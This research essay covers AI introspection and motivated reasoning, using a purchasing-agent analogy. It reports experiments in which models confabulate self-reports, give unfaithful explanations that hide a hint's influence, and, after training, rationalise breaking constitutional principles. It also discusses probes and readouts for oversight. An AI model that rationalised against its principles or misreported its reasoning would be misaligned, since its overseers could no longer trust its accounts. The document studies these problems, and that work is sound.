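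A purchaser that cites "best value" has not denied that familiarity played a part, since nobody lists every influence on a choice. The manager should therefore ask directly whether it mattered that A was the current supplier. The stocking buyers denied the influence when asked, which is stronger evidence against their accounts than their failure to mention it. But people can also agree too readily that something influenced them, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did, so the manager should also ask about something that made no difference when it was changed, such as the typeface of the quotes. If the purchaser says that A's being the current supplier mattered and the typeface did not, its account has passed a harder test, though an outsider who knew about purchasing might have given the same two answers.

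## Looking inside a language model for the source of its self-report

Even if the purchaser is right that it was influenced by A being the current supplier and not by the typeface, it may only have guessed correctly. Asking more questions of this kind won't show whether it guessed or introspected, because both can produce the same words. But if the purchaser is a language model, researchers can examine the computation behind its answer.

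A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the last layer's output determines which token the model is likely to write next. Researchers call the numbers inside the network activations, and many concepts correspond roughly to directions in these activations. For example, researchers can record a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtract its activations on ordinary text. The difference is a direction that represents something like capitals or shouting. Researchers can then add this direction to the activations while the model does something else, which is a form of steering. This puts a state with known content inside the model, so they can compare the model's report with it.

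### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used steering to test for introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In some trials he added the direction for a word such as "bread" or "secrecy" while the model read and answered the question, and in others he added nothing.

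Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of the trials with an injection, at the best of the many combinations of layer and strength that Lindsey tried. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. In most of the trials where it failed, the model reported nothing, sometimes while the injection was visibly affecting it. With "ocean" injected, the model once denied any injected thought and then said that the ocean remained calm.

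A reply counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before it mentioned the word. Injecting a concept makes a model likely to talk about it anyway, so a model that first wrote "bread" could have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found no increase in yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not seem to claim a detection just so that it could mention the word. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

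If someone asks a steered model what it is thinking about, it can answer "bread" just because steering has made that word likely. The question about detection is harder because, to answer that it has noticed an unusual thought, the model needs some internal representation of the thought as unusual. Lindsey calls this a metacognitive representation and acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of one.

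Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the purchaser's case because it concerns what a model meant to do. He asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he had injected the direction for "bread" while the model read the original sentence, it more often said it had meant to say the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the direction after the reply had no such effect, so the model's answer seems to depend on activations from before the reply.

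That is evidence that an earlier internal state affected the model's report of an intention. But the report was false, because Lindsey had written the word himself. A model's report can therefore depend on its earlier state and still be wrong about what that state caused.

### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

Lindsey did not establish how the models detected injections. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model detected about 39 per cent of injections at the layer and strength they used, with no false alarms. They found features (patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of input) that push the model towards answering "No", and called them gates. An injection activates many other features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and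 so make "Yes" possible. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

Naming the concept depended mostly on something other than the gates. When the researchers wrote the start of the answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about") and had the model complete it, the model named the correct concept 57.7 per cent of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2 per cent.

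The ability to tell trials with injections from ordinary ones seems to come from a particular stage of training. Gemma's base model reported detecting something in about 40 per cent of trials, with or without an injection. In OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions, the ability was still missing after supervised fine-tuning and appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

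Training can also suppress true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. So a model's "No" may reflect a learned reluctance to claim inner states. If the purchaser denies preferring its current supplier, a similar reluctance could be the cause.

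*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect up to 54 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75 per cent of those answers were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 per cent.

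The models' wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concept and tended to be concrete, common and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the content, a model with "ocean" injected should sometimes have guessed "water" or "ship". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice an effect and then fill in a plausible cause.

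Two further results support this reading. In one test, the researchers stopped steering Qwen just before it began its reply. It detected about as many injections as before, but named the right concept much less often when the injection was in a middle or late layer. In the other test, correct guesses appeared about 15 to 43 words into the reply, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong guesses, perhaps because continued steering gradually pushed the model towards the right word.

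Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that this kind of experiment can easily mislead. At many layers, steering made Qwen as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished itself from other models, it claimed 29 per cent of the time that the experimenter had given it the feeling of having hands. At such layers, Qwen still detected its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so they believe that a real effect remains.

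Neither follow-up tested the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may have better access to content. Other researchers found that information about the injected concept persists in a model's stored activations after the steering stops. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist without the model being able to use it for introspection. They also say that models may use different mechanisms to know their preferences and to detect injections.

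That last point matters because a report of a goal has to say what the goal is. A manager would learn very little from a purchaser that could sense something inside it affecting its orders but could not tell whether it was price or loyalty. Reporting a goal also takes a different skill from noticing anomalies. An injected direction is out of place in the conversation, but a purchaser that has always favoured its current supplier has nothing unusual to notice. So these results make it more plausible that a model can report on its own states, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can report its goals.

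### Planting preferences and asking for them

It is more useful to give a model a preference and ask the model to describe it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters, such as choosing between flats for Macbeth. The flats differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher weighted total. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

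The models could not guess the weights by common sense, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights they were using, much as the manager estimated what incumbency was worth to the purchaser. They also asked the models how heavily each attribute counted, in separate conversations where the models could not see those choices.

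The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that the choices revealed.

| Reports compared with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
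| Unplanted weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not learned the characters' choices, could not guess the planted weights. The trained models could partly state them, though nobody had taught them to. Their reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights, and so account for about 29 per cent of the variation.

Plunkett and colleagues then taught the models to report correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Accuracy rose to about 0.75, which accounts for about 55 per cent of the variation. It also rose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences the researchers had not planted. The highest accuracy they cite for people reporting their own attribute weights is about 0.80.

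These results look much better than the models' poor predictions of how often they would misbehave, but the tasks are very different. To report Macbeth's weights, a model is given five labelled attributes and only has to rate how much each one counts.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to have shown introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices could have made two separate changes in the model, one that led it to pick flats with low ceilings and another that led it to say Macbeth likes them. The description would then be accurate without depending on whatever makes the choices. Similarly, a new employee who watches an experienced buyer may learn both how to order and how to talk about orders, and might keep talking the same way after starting to order differently.

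### Do the choice and the report have a common cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tried to settle this by repeating the training on Qwen3-32B, an open model whose internals they could examine. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, and tested it at different points during training. They call a self-report "faithful" if it matches the model's choices and "grounded" if it arises from the process it describes. This report uses "accurate" instead of "faithful", because an explanation can match the choices without coming from the process that produced them.

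The model learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the planted weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model learned to report accurately even though the researchers had trained it only on choices.

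To see what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers and noted the layer at which the model's choices and reports broke down. In the later version of the model, they broke down five to six layers earlier, out of 64, than in the version that reported badly, so the information about preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network. The researchers suggest that the parts of the model that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough.

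They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to choose well but could not report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer weights. This is good evidence that the location of a preference matters. It does not explain why the larger model's preferences moved to earlier layers without such restrictions. A larger Gemma model also did not show the same delay between choosing and reporting.

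The researchers also measured whether the same components drove both tasks. Suppose the purchaser had only three components, and somebody had measured how much each one influenced its order and two possible explanations of it:

| Component | Order | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the quotes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Tracks the current supplier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Supplies phrases that purchasers often use | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

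Let dᵢ be component i's influence on the decision and rᵢ its influence on the report. The cosine similarity of the two patterns is

Σ dᵢrᵢ / √(Σ dᵢ² · Σ rᵢ²)

It equals 1 when the two sets of influences have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. For explanation A, the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.59 and the bottom is about 0.597, which gives 0.99. For explanation B, the result is 0.26. Both explanations might read "I chose the cheapest", but only A comes mainly from the component that chose the supplier.

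Atkinson and colleagues made this comparison for 32 pairs of small adapters, each trained on one new character. In each pair, one adapter was added to the version of the model that reported accurately and the other to the version that did not. They estimated how much every part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between the two sets of estimates was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, influence on both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate group, influence on reports also peaked at layer 38, but influence on choices peaked at layer 49.

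Because these contributions are estimates, the researchers also tested them directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect, which suggests that much of what produced their choices also produced their reports.

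A manager cannot yet use the method to decide whether to trust one particular purchaser. An accurate reporter one standard deviation (0.26) below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as the average inaccurate reporter. The accurate adapters also all shared one underlying version of the model and the inaccurate ones another, so the difference in similarity might partly reflect longer training. Atkinson and colleagues also looked at 100 characters within the less accurate version, where this problem does not arise. The reports were slightly more accurate for characters with higher similarity, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

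Some models may give accurate reports for the wrong reason. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low similarity score could be a "correct confabulator". An example is a purchaser that did choose the cheapest option, but says "I chose the cheapest" because purchasers usually say so. A false report could also have a high similarity score. The score does not take the meaning of the statement into account, so a component that compares prices could drive both the order and a false statement about it.

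### When a self-report counts as evidence

None of the small open models that Šekrst studied met both conditions mentioned earlier: a self-report must be about the system that produces it, and it must depend on the state it reports. The conditions apply equally to claims and denials. If a developer trains a purchaser to say that it has goals of its own, or that it has none, its saying so is no evidence that the statement is true.

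The trained self-descriptions also depended heavily on the chat format, the hidden markers that show the model whose turn it is to speak. Without these markers, the models largely went back to describing themselves as base models do. Šekrst concludes that the descriptions belong to the assistant character that the format calls up. This makes them poor evidence about a stable inner state, but a report that changes with the format can still be correct, because a purchaser's goals might change with the format too. Researchers need to test whether the state and the report change together.

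To do that, they have to identify the state by some means other than the report. Lindsey knew what was in the model because he had put it there, and Plunkett and colleagues worked out the weights from the models' choices. Johansson and colleagues had recorded people's original choices, so they could tell when people were explaining choices they had not made. If the only evidence for a state is what the agent says about it, nobody can tell whether the report is accurate or just plausible.

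### Turning activations into English

Instead of relying on a model's self-report, researchers can try to translate its activations directly into English. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, which do this with two modified copies of a model. The first copy describes an activation in words. The second reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in one layer's activations.

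Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a state described as being active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without making the reconstruction any worse.

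An intervention can test such a claim. In an earlier experiment described by Šekrst and Geld, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put in a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, and both might score equally well on reconstruction, but only the first indicates how the model got from the question to its answer.

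Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tested how much each claim in the descriptions contributed to the reconstruction. Removing a true claim about the input text did more harm than removing a false one, which suggests that training should favour the truth. But removing a false claim on a related subject did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim, so the related ones were helping. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstruction rewards closeness rather than truth. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The test covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and not claims about the model's goals or reasoning.

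The readouts can still be useful. An automated auditor that used them found why a deliberately flawed model misbehaved, without access to the data that caused the problem. In another test, researchers edited one description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", then steered the model with the resulting difference. The model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld agree that this is sensible, but point out that hidden goals, which people most want the tool to find, are the hardest to confirm.

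A readout might describe the purchaser as "trying to protect its relationship with the current supplier". The manager should treat this like any other stated goal, because the description comes from a language model that learned to write plausible descriptions and whose training began with summaries of text that Claude had written. To test the claim, the manager could have somebody weaken the internal state behind the readout and see whether the purchaser switches suppliers more often. If it does, that would show only that the state makes the purchaser more likely to stay with its current supplier. The state might represent a goal, an instruction in the prompt, or a tendency to sign.

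### From planted preferences to ordinary goals

The experiments with planted preferences show that a language model can learn a preference from examples and then describe it fairly accurately, sometimes using many of the same internal mechanisms for both. It is less clear how often this happens with goals a model learns in ordinary training.

The planted preferences belonged to fictional characters, so a model that states how much Macbeth cares about ceilings is reporting something it learned, but not obviously a preference of its own. The preferences were also simple weighted sums of five named attributes. A purchaser's operative goal may not take that form, and if it renews contracts out of habit, there may be no weights to report. The most important influence on its choices might also be something nobody thought to list.

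A model can't use common sense to guess weights that were chosen at random, but it might be able to guess its ordinary goals that way. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest of the Qwen models that Atkinson and colleagues tested gave reports that were better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense guided both the choices and the reports. Common sense may also explain the initial correlations of 0.40 and 0.46 that Plunkett and colleagues found for unplanted preferences. It is less able to explain the rise to about 0.70, since training on random weights could not have taught the models what a character such as Jean Valjean likes for breakfast. But the training might have taught them to use the scale better, and Plunkett and colleagues tested only reports of weights in this kind of choice.

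Developers also have reasons to train an assistant to call itself impartial or helpful, but no reason to train it to misreport a planted preference, such as Macbeth's preference about ceilings. A model acting as a purchaser could therefore describe planted preferences accurately and still give a stock answer about its own.

A manager with access to the purchaser's internals could first plant a random preference in a copy of it, such as a preference for a particular colour of packaging, and ask the copy to describe what it wants. If the copy can't, the manager has little reason to trust the original on subtler matters. If it can, the manager could then find and weaken the purchaser's components that favour the current supplier. Suppose the purchaser then switches suppliers more often, and the manager asks it to explain its choices in a conversation where it cannot see its new orders. If it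 used to say that familiarity mattered to it and now says that familiarity matters less, its report probably depends on what drives its choices. If it gives the same explanation as before, the explanation probably comes from somewhere else.

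## Telling motivated reasoning from ordinary error

A purchaser can accurately report what drives its choices and still reason badly. Suppose it compares total costs, as it says it does, but always estimates the cost of switching suppliers at 9 dollars a part when its records suggest about 6. This may be an ordinary error, such as counting a delivery charge twice. Or it may be motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion is biased towards what the purchaser wants or what earns it a reward.

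To tell motivated reasoning from ordinary error, a manager can keep the evidence the same and change only what a purchaser gains from the conclusion. For example, the manager could give a group of purchasing agents the same file and toss a coin in front of each one to decide whether that agent gets a bonus for renewing or for switching. The agents should see the toss because they might take a bonus the manager chose as a sign of which supplier the manager thinks is cheaper. If the agents put the cost of switching at 9 dollars on average when renewing pays the bonus, and at 5 dollars when switching does, the bonus has moved their conclusions. An ordinary error, such as counting a delivery charge twice, would have raised both estimates equally.

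The gap doesn't show which estimate is further from the truth, so the manager would also want a group with no bonus. Some agents may also be lying, writing 9 dollars to get the bonus when they privately believe the cost is 6. The manager could check this by also paying them for accurate estimates. If the gap remains even when a false estimate would lose them more money than the bonus is worth, the agents probably believe what they wrote.

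### Accuracy goals and directional goals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal that affect reasoning: accuracy goals, where a person wants the right conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular conclusion.

Wanting to be accurate often makes people more careful. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. Careful thought can also make a judgement worse. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant facts.

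Kunda argued that directional goals work by influencing which beliefs and rules people retrieve from memory. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember her good marks more readily than her bad ones. She feels objective because each memory is genuine, and she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought up different memories. But she still needs a case that would convince a neutral observer, which limits what she can conclude. Similarly, a purchaser that wants to renew might put the cost of switching at 9 dollars, but it would struggle to justify 90.

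Motivated reasoning can also lead to a better answer. In one puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green, and people estimate the chance that the witness is right. They usually ignore how common green cars are. When researchers asked people to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they took how common green cars are into account and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. They had a motive to find a rule that helped their client, and the rule happened to be correct. Kunda points out that playing a lawyer may instead have made them think harder. To exclude this explanation, the researchers would have had to check whether the "lawyers" also used the rule when green cars were common and using it would have hurt the client.

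In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the set-up. The researchers said they were testing people for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. The researchers had told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

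This resembles the manager's coin toss in that everyone saw the same strip, but the participants presumably thought they were healthy before they took the test. Given that belief, a result indicating that they were unhealthy was more likely to be a mistake, so they had some reason to give it more time.

### How different beliefs can look like motives

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a study is equally likely to be reliable or useless. A reliable study reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time, and a useless one is a coin flip. The study supports some claim, to which a reader had given probability p. A reliable study would support the claim with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and a useless one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now think the study reliable with probability

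[0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)] / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) + 0.5]

For a reader who gave the claim 80 per cent, this is 0.74 / 1.24, or about 0.60. For one who gave it 20 per cent, it is 0.26 / 0.76, or about 0.34. The same approach gives each reader's new probability for the claim itself.

| Claim, before reading | Study is reliable, after reading | Claim, after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
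| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

The believer and the sceptic have both moved towards the claim, as they should, but they disagree about the quality of the same study. An observer might accuse both of motivated reasoning, although neither has any stake in the answer.

The saliva test fits this pattern. A person who is 80 per cent sure of being healthy should put the probability that such a test is reliable at 0.60 after a "healthy" result and 0.34 after a "deficient" one. Ditto and Lopez could not remove this difference by randomly assigning people to the two groups, because only one group received a result that contradicted what they already believed.

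Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs in political psychology change more than participants' motivation. In the first, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but researchers vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. In the second, researchers vary which party endorses a piece of information. Someone who thinks their party usually backs good policies, for example, can reasonably treat its endorsement as evidence.

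Kunda was aware of this objection, which critics of motivational theories had pressed in the 1970s. She discusses a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read about two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side was more critical of the methods in the study that contradicted it. The calculation above would predict this without any motive. But the two sides also ended up further apart, whereas in the calculation two opposing studies of the same kind would leave both readers' beliefs unchanged. This is some, but not strong, evidence of motive, because the participants had also read criticisms of each study. Before they read the criticisms, a single study moved both sides toward its finding.

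### Experiments that separate motive from belief

Researchers can get around the problem by comparing people who share a belief but differ in what they stand to lose. Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as minor. The threat to the reader explains these results better than prior beliefs do if men and women had similar beliefs about caffeine, which Kunda had to assume.

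An even simpler approach is to tell people the probabilities. In a 1951 study, children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack whose proportions they knew. More of them expected a picture when pictures earned them a point than when pictures lost them one. Kunda suggests that the children may have changed only their view of whether, say, 60 per cent counts as likely, and not their estimates of the probability.

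*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) applies this idea to subjects on which people already have opinions. Participants gave their median estimate of a quantity, meaning the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source of unknown honesty then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate. By their own estimates, both messages were equally likely to be true, so neither gave them any reason to trust or distrust the source. They were in the same position as the reader in the middle row of the table, who still thinks the study is reliable with probability 0.50.

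Participants nevertheless put more trust in messages that suited their politics. Thaler found this on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The design also rules out confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, because neither message agrees with a person's median more than the other does.

People rarely receive news in this form, however. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tests for motivated reasoning with realistic political information by varying the order in which people receive it. A rational person who learns two facts should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. But if the first fact creates a motive, it can bias how the person reads the second.

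Their first experiment used real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants saw examples of politicians who had endorsed a proposition, and some also saw reasons for or against it. If partisanship biases reasoning, an endorsement from one's own party should have more effect when it comes before the reasons. Little and Nunnari found no sign of this, and no sign that people better remembered reasons that agreed with an endorsement they had already seen.

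In the second experiment, the researchers removed the party information and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading the information about it, and others learned it afterwards. In the group that learned afterwards, people arguing for the proposition were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it. In the group that knew in advance, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Writing an argument may explain the first figure, but the increase must come from knowing one's side while reading. Participants' beliefs, recorded during the experiment, suggest that they drifted towards their assigned side as they read, and that this accounts for about half of the increase. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

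### Has politically motivated reasoning held up?

The patterns that first persuaded psychologists that motivated reasoning occurs are easy to reproduce, but people with different beliefs and no motive to reach a particular conclusion could produce all of the following results. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that people rated arguments on affirmative action and gun control as stronger when they already agreed with them, and argued mainly against the others. Little and Nunnari's participants also found reasons more persuasive when they fit their existing views, and an endorsement from their own party moved their votes more than twice as much as a good reason did.

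The cleaner tests give conflicting results. Thaler found a partisan bias on every topic in the list above, while Little and Nunnari found none until people had to argue. The topics may explain some of the difference. Thaler asked about issues that openly divide the parties, whereas Little and Nunnari needed propositions with support in both parties, and many participants may not have cared whether their party was right about those. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet cleanly manipulated the partisan motive itself.

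Conflict seems to make people harder to persuade. According to *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, partisans respond to evidence, but hostility weakens the effect. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment in which a language model wrote tailored counterarguments to each participant's most deeply held views. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, but abusive ones pushed them further towards their original position. These results fit the idea that people reason in a biased way when they feel they are in an argument. However, abuse is also evidence about whoever wrote it, so it may be reasonable to distrust an abusive source.

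The way the manager asks a question could therefore create the bias that the question is meant to detect. A purchaser that has to defend last month's renewal before it sees the new quotes is in the same position as the participants who knew their side in advance. The manager should have the purchaser assess the quotes first.

### Why people reason this way

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved for argument, to persuade others and to judge what they say. A person who wants to win an argument needs reasons for their own side and can leave opponents to supply reasons for the other. On this theory, one-sided reasoning is normal when people reason alone, and disagreement with others should help correct it.

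William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. A liar has to remember two versions of events and may look nervous, while someone who believes the false version has neither problem. This theory predicts that people's private beliefs will shift whenever they have something to gain from convincing others.

Little and Nunnari's second experiment fits both theories. Participants' beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect. But the shift could equally be a side effect of searching for arguments, which is what Mercier and Sperber would expect.

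A forum essay, *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, objects that people also do this when there is no one else to persuade. Its example is someone playing the computer game Civilization at 10 pm who knows it is bedtime but thinks that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that half an hour won't matter. The essay adds that people often invent excuses when an apology would serve them better socially.

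A defender of the social theories could reply that a habit of mind that evolved for dealing with others may persist in private. The essay already addresses this objection, arguing that nobody would have predicted the late-night gamer from the social theories. This is fair, though the essay's examples come from everyday experience rather than experiments.

The essay explains this by proposing that people have two systems for evaluating plans. The older one looks for whatever will feel good soon, and the newer one considers long-term consequences. The older system tries out thoughts until it finds one that the newer system accepts, such as "half an hour won't matter". If this is right, the gamer's stated goal of going to bed is sincere and comes from a system that does plan, but the older system is choosing the actions.

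One reader objected that gamblers overestimate their chances in a lottery, even though this mistaken belief has no obvious short-term benefit unless the belief itself is pleasant. Another argued that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. If a brain plans by searching for thoughts that seem good, it will also learn that it can avoid unpleasant possibilities by not thinking about them. Biased reasoning would then be a natural fault of an otherwise useful way of planning, and other mammals might have it too. There is little direct evidence for any of these proposals.

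### Training a model and then changing its instructions

With language models, researchers can create the reward themselves. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model prompted to write out its reasoning before answering. They trained five separate versions to comply with harmful requests, prefer safe options, prefer risky options, prefer a small payoff now, or prefer a larger payoff later. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every training question, and the training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the scores did not target how the model reasoned.

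The researchers then tested each version on about 60 new questions. This time the prompt included a "constitution", a list of principles contrary to what the training had rewarded. As training went on, all five versions broke these principles more often and wrote more reasoning that reinterpreted them or played them down. In one case, the principle was to seek the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate payoff, dismissing the later one with the remark "I may not even need it in a year".

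A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from a single setting. The two scores were identical in 27 cases and within one point in 46.

Howe and Carroll trained only one fairly small model and ran each experiment once, so they could not report error bars. Another limitation is that the main prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles, which comes close to asking it to look for justifications. The model broke the principles less often when a stricter prompt told it simply to follow them. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training under that prompt, but less smoothly.

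The objection about prior beliefs applies here too. Training may have taught the model that immediate payoffs are better, and that belief may then have affected how it read the constitution. Researchers could test this by asking the trained model whether another model's choices followed the principles. If it judges those choices correctly and misreads the same principles only when defending its own, a mistaken belief about payoffs would not explain the difference.

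Howe and Carroll separate motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A purchaser might sincerely talk itself into a switching cost of 9 dollars and write down every step. Its account would be faithful, but the reasoning would still be motivated. Another purchaser might pick a supplier out of habit and then write an impartial comparison that played no part in the choice. That account would be unfaithful but not motivated. Anyone who oversees a model by reading its reasoning therefore has to check both whether the reasoning is sound and whether it produced the model's choice.

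### Detecting it from activations

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to detect motivated reasoning inside the model. They gave three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already written in the model's name, or a label in the question's formatting. They called a case motivated if the model changed its answer to match the hint, aligned if it gave the hinted answer either way, and resistant if it kept a different answer. For the expert and formatting hints, they discarded replies that seemed to mention the hint.

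They then trained probes, small programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations. For three of the four question sets, they used 3,200 questions for training and another 800 for testing. For the fourth, they used 800 and 200.

The first probes used activations from before the model had written any reasoning to predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. They scored between 65 and 82 per cent. This score is the chance that a probe rates a random motivated case higher than a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50. These early probes distinguished motivated cases from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all the reasoning. Probes that used activations from after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for Llama.

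Probes could also often recover which answer the hint had suggested. On one set of questions with an expert's hint, a probe on a middle layer of Qwen was right 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy dropped almost to chance midway through and rose again to 95 per cent by the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it settles on an answer. But probes could recover the hint even when the model did not follow it, so recovering it does not show that the model used it.

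The early probes may also be detecting something other than a plan to rationalise. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it is uncertain of the answer, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin say researchers still need to find out which features the probes rely on and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

A more basic problem with calling these cases motivated is that an expert's opinion is evidence, and a sensible reasoner who is unsure should sometimes change their answer because of it. A test for motive should change the model's rewards while keeping its information the same, but the hint changed only its information. The models were wrong to write as if they had worked out the answer without help, and this makes their explanations unfaithful. But it doesn't show that they favoured a conclusion because they wanted it.

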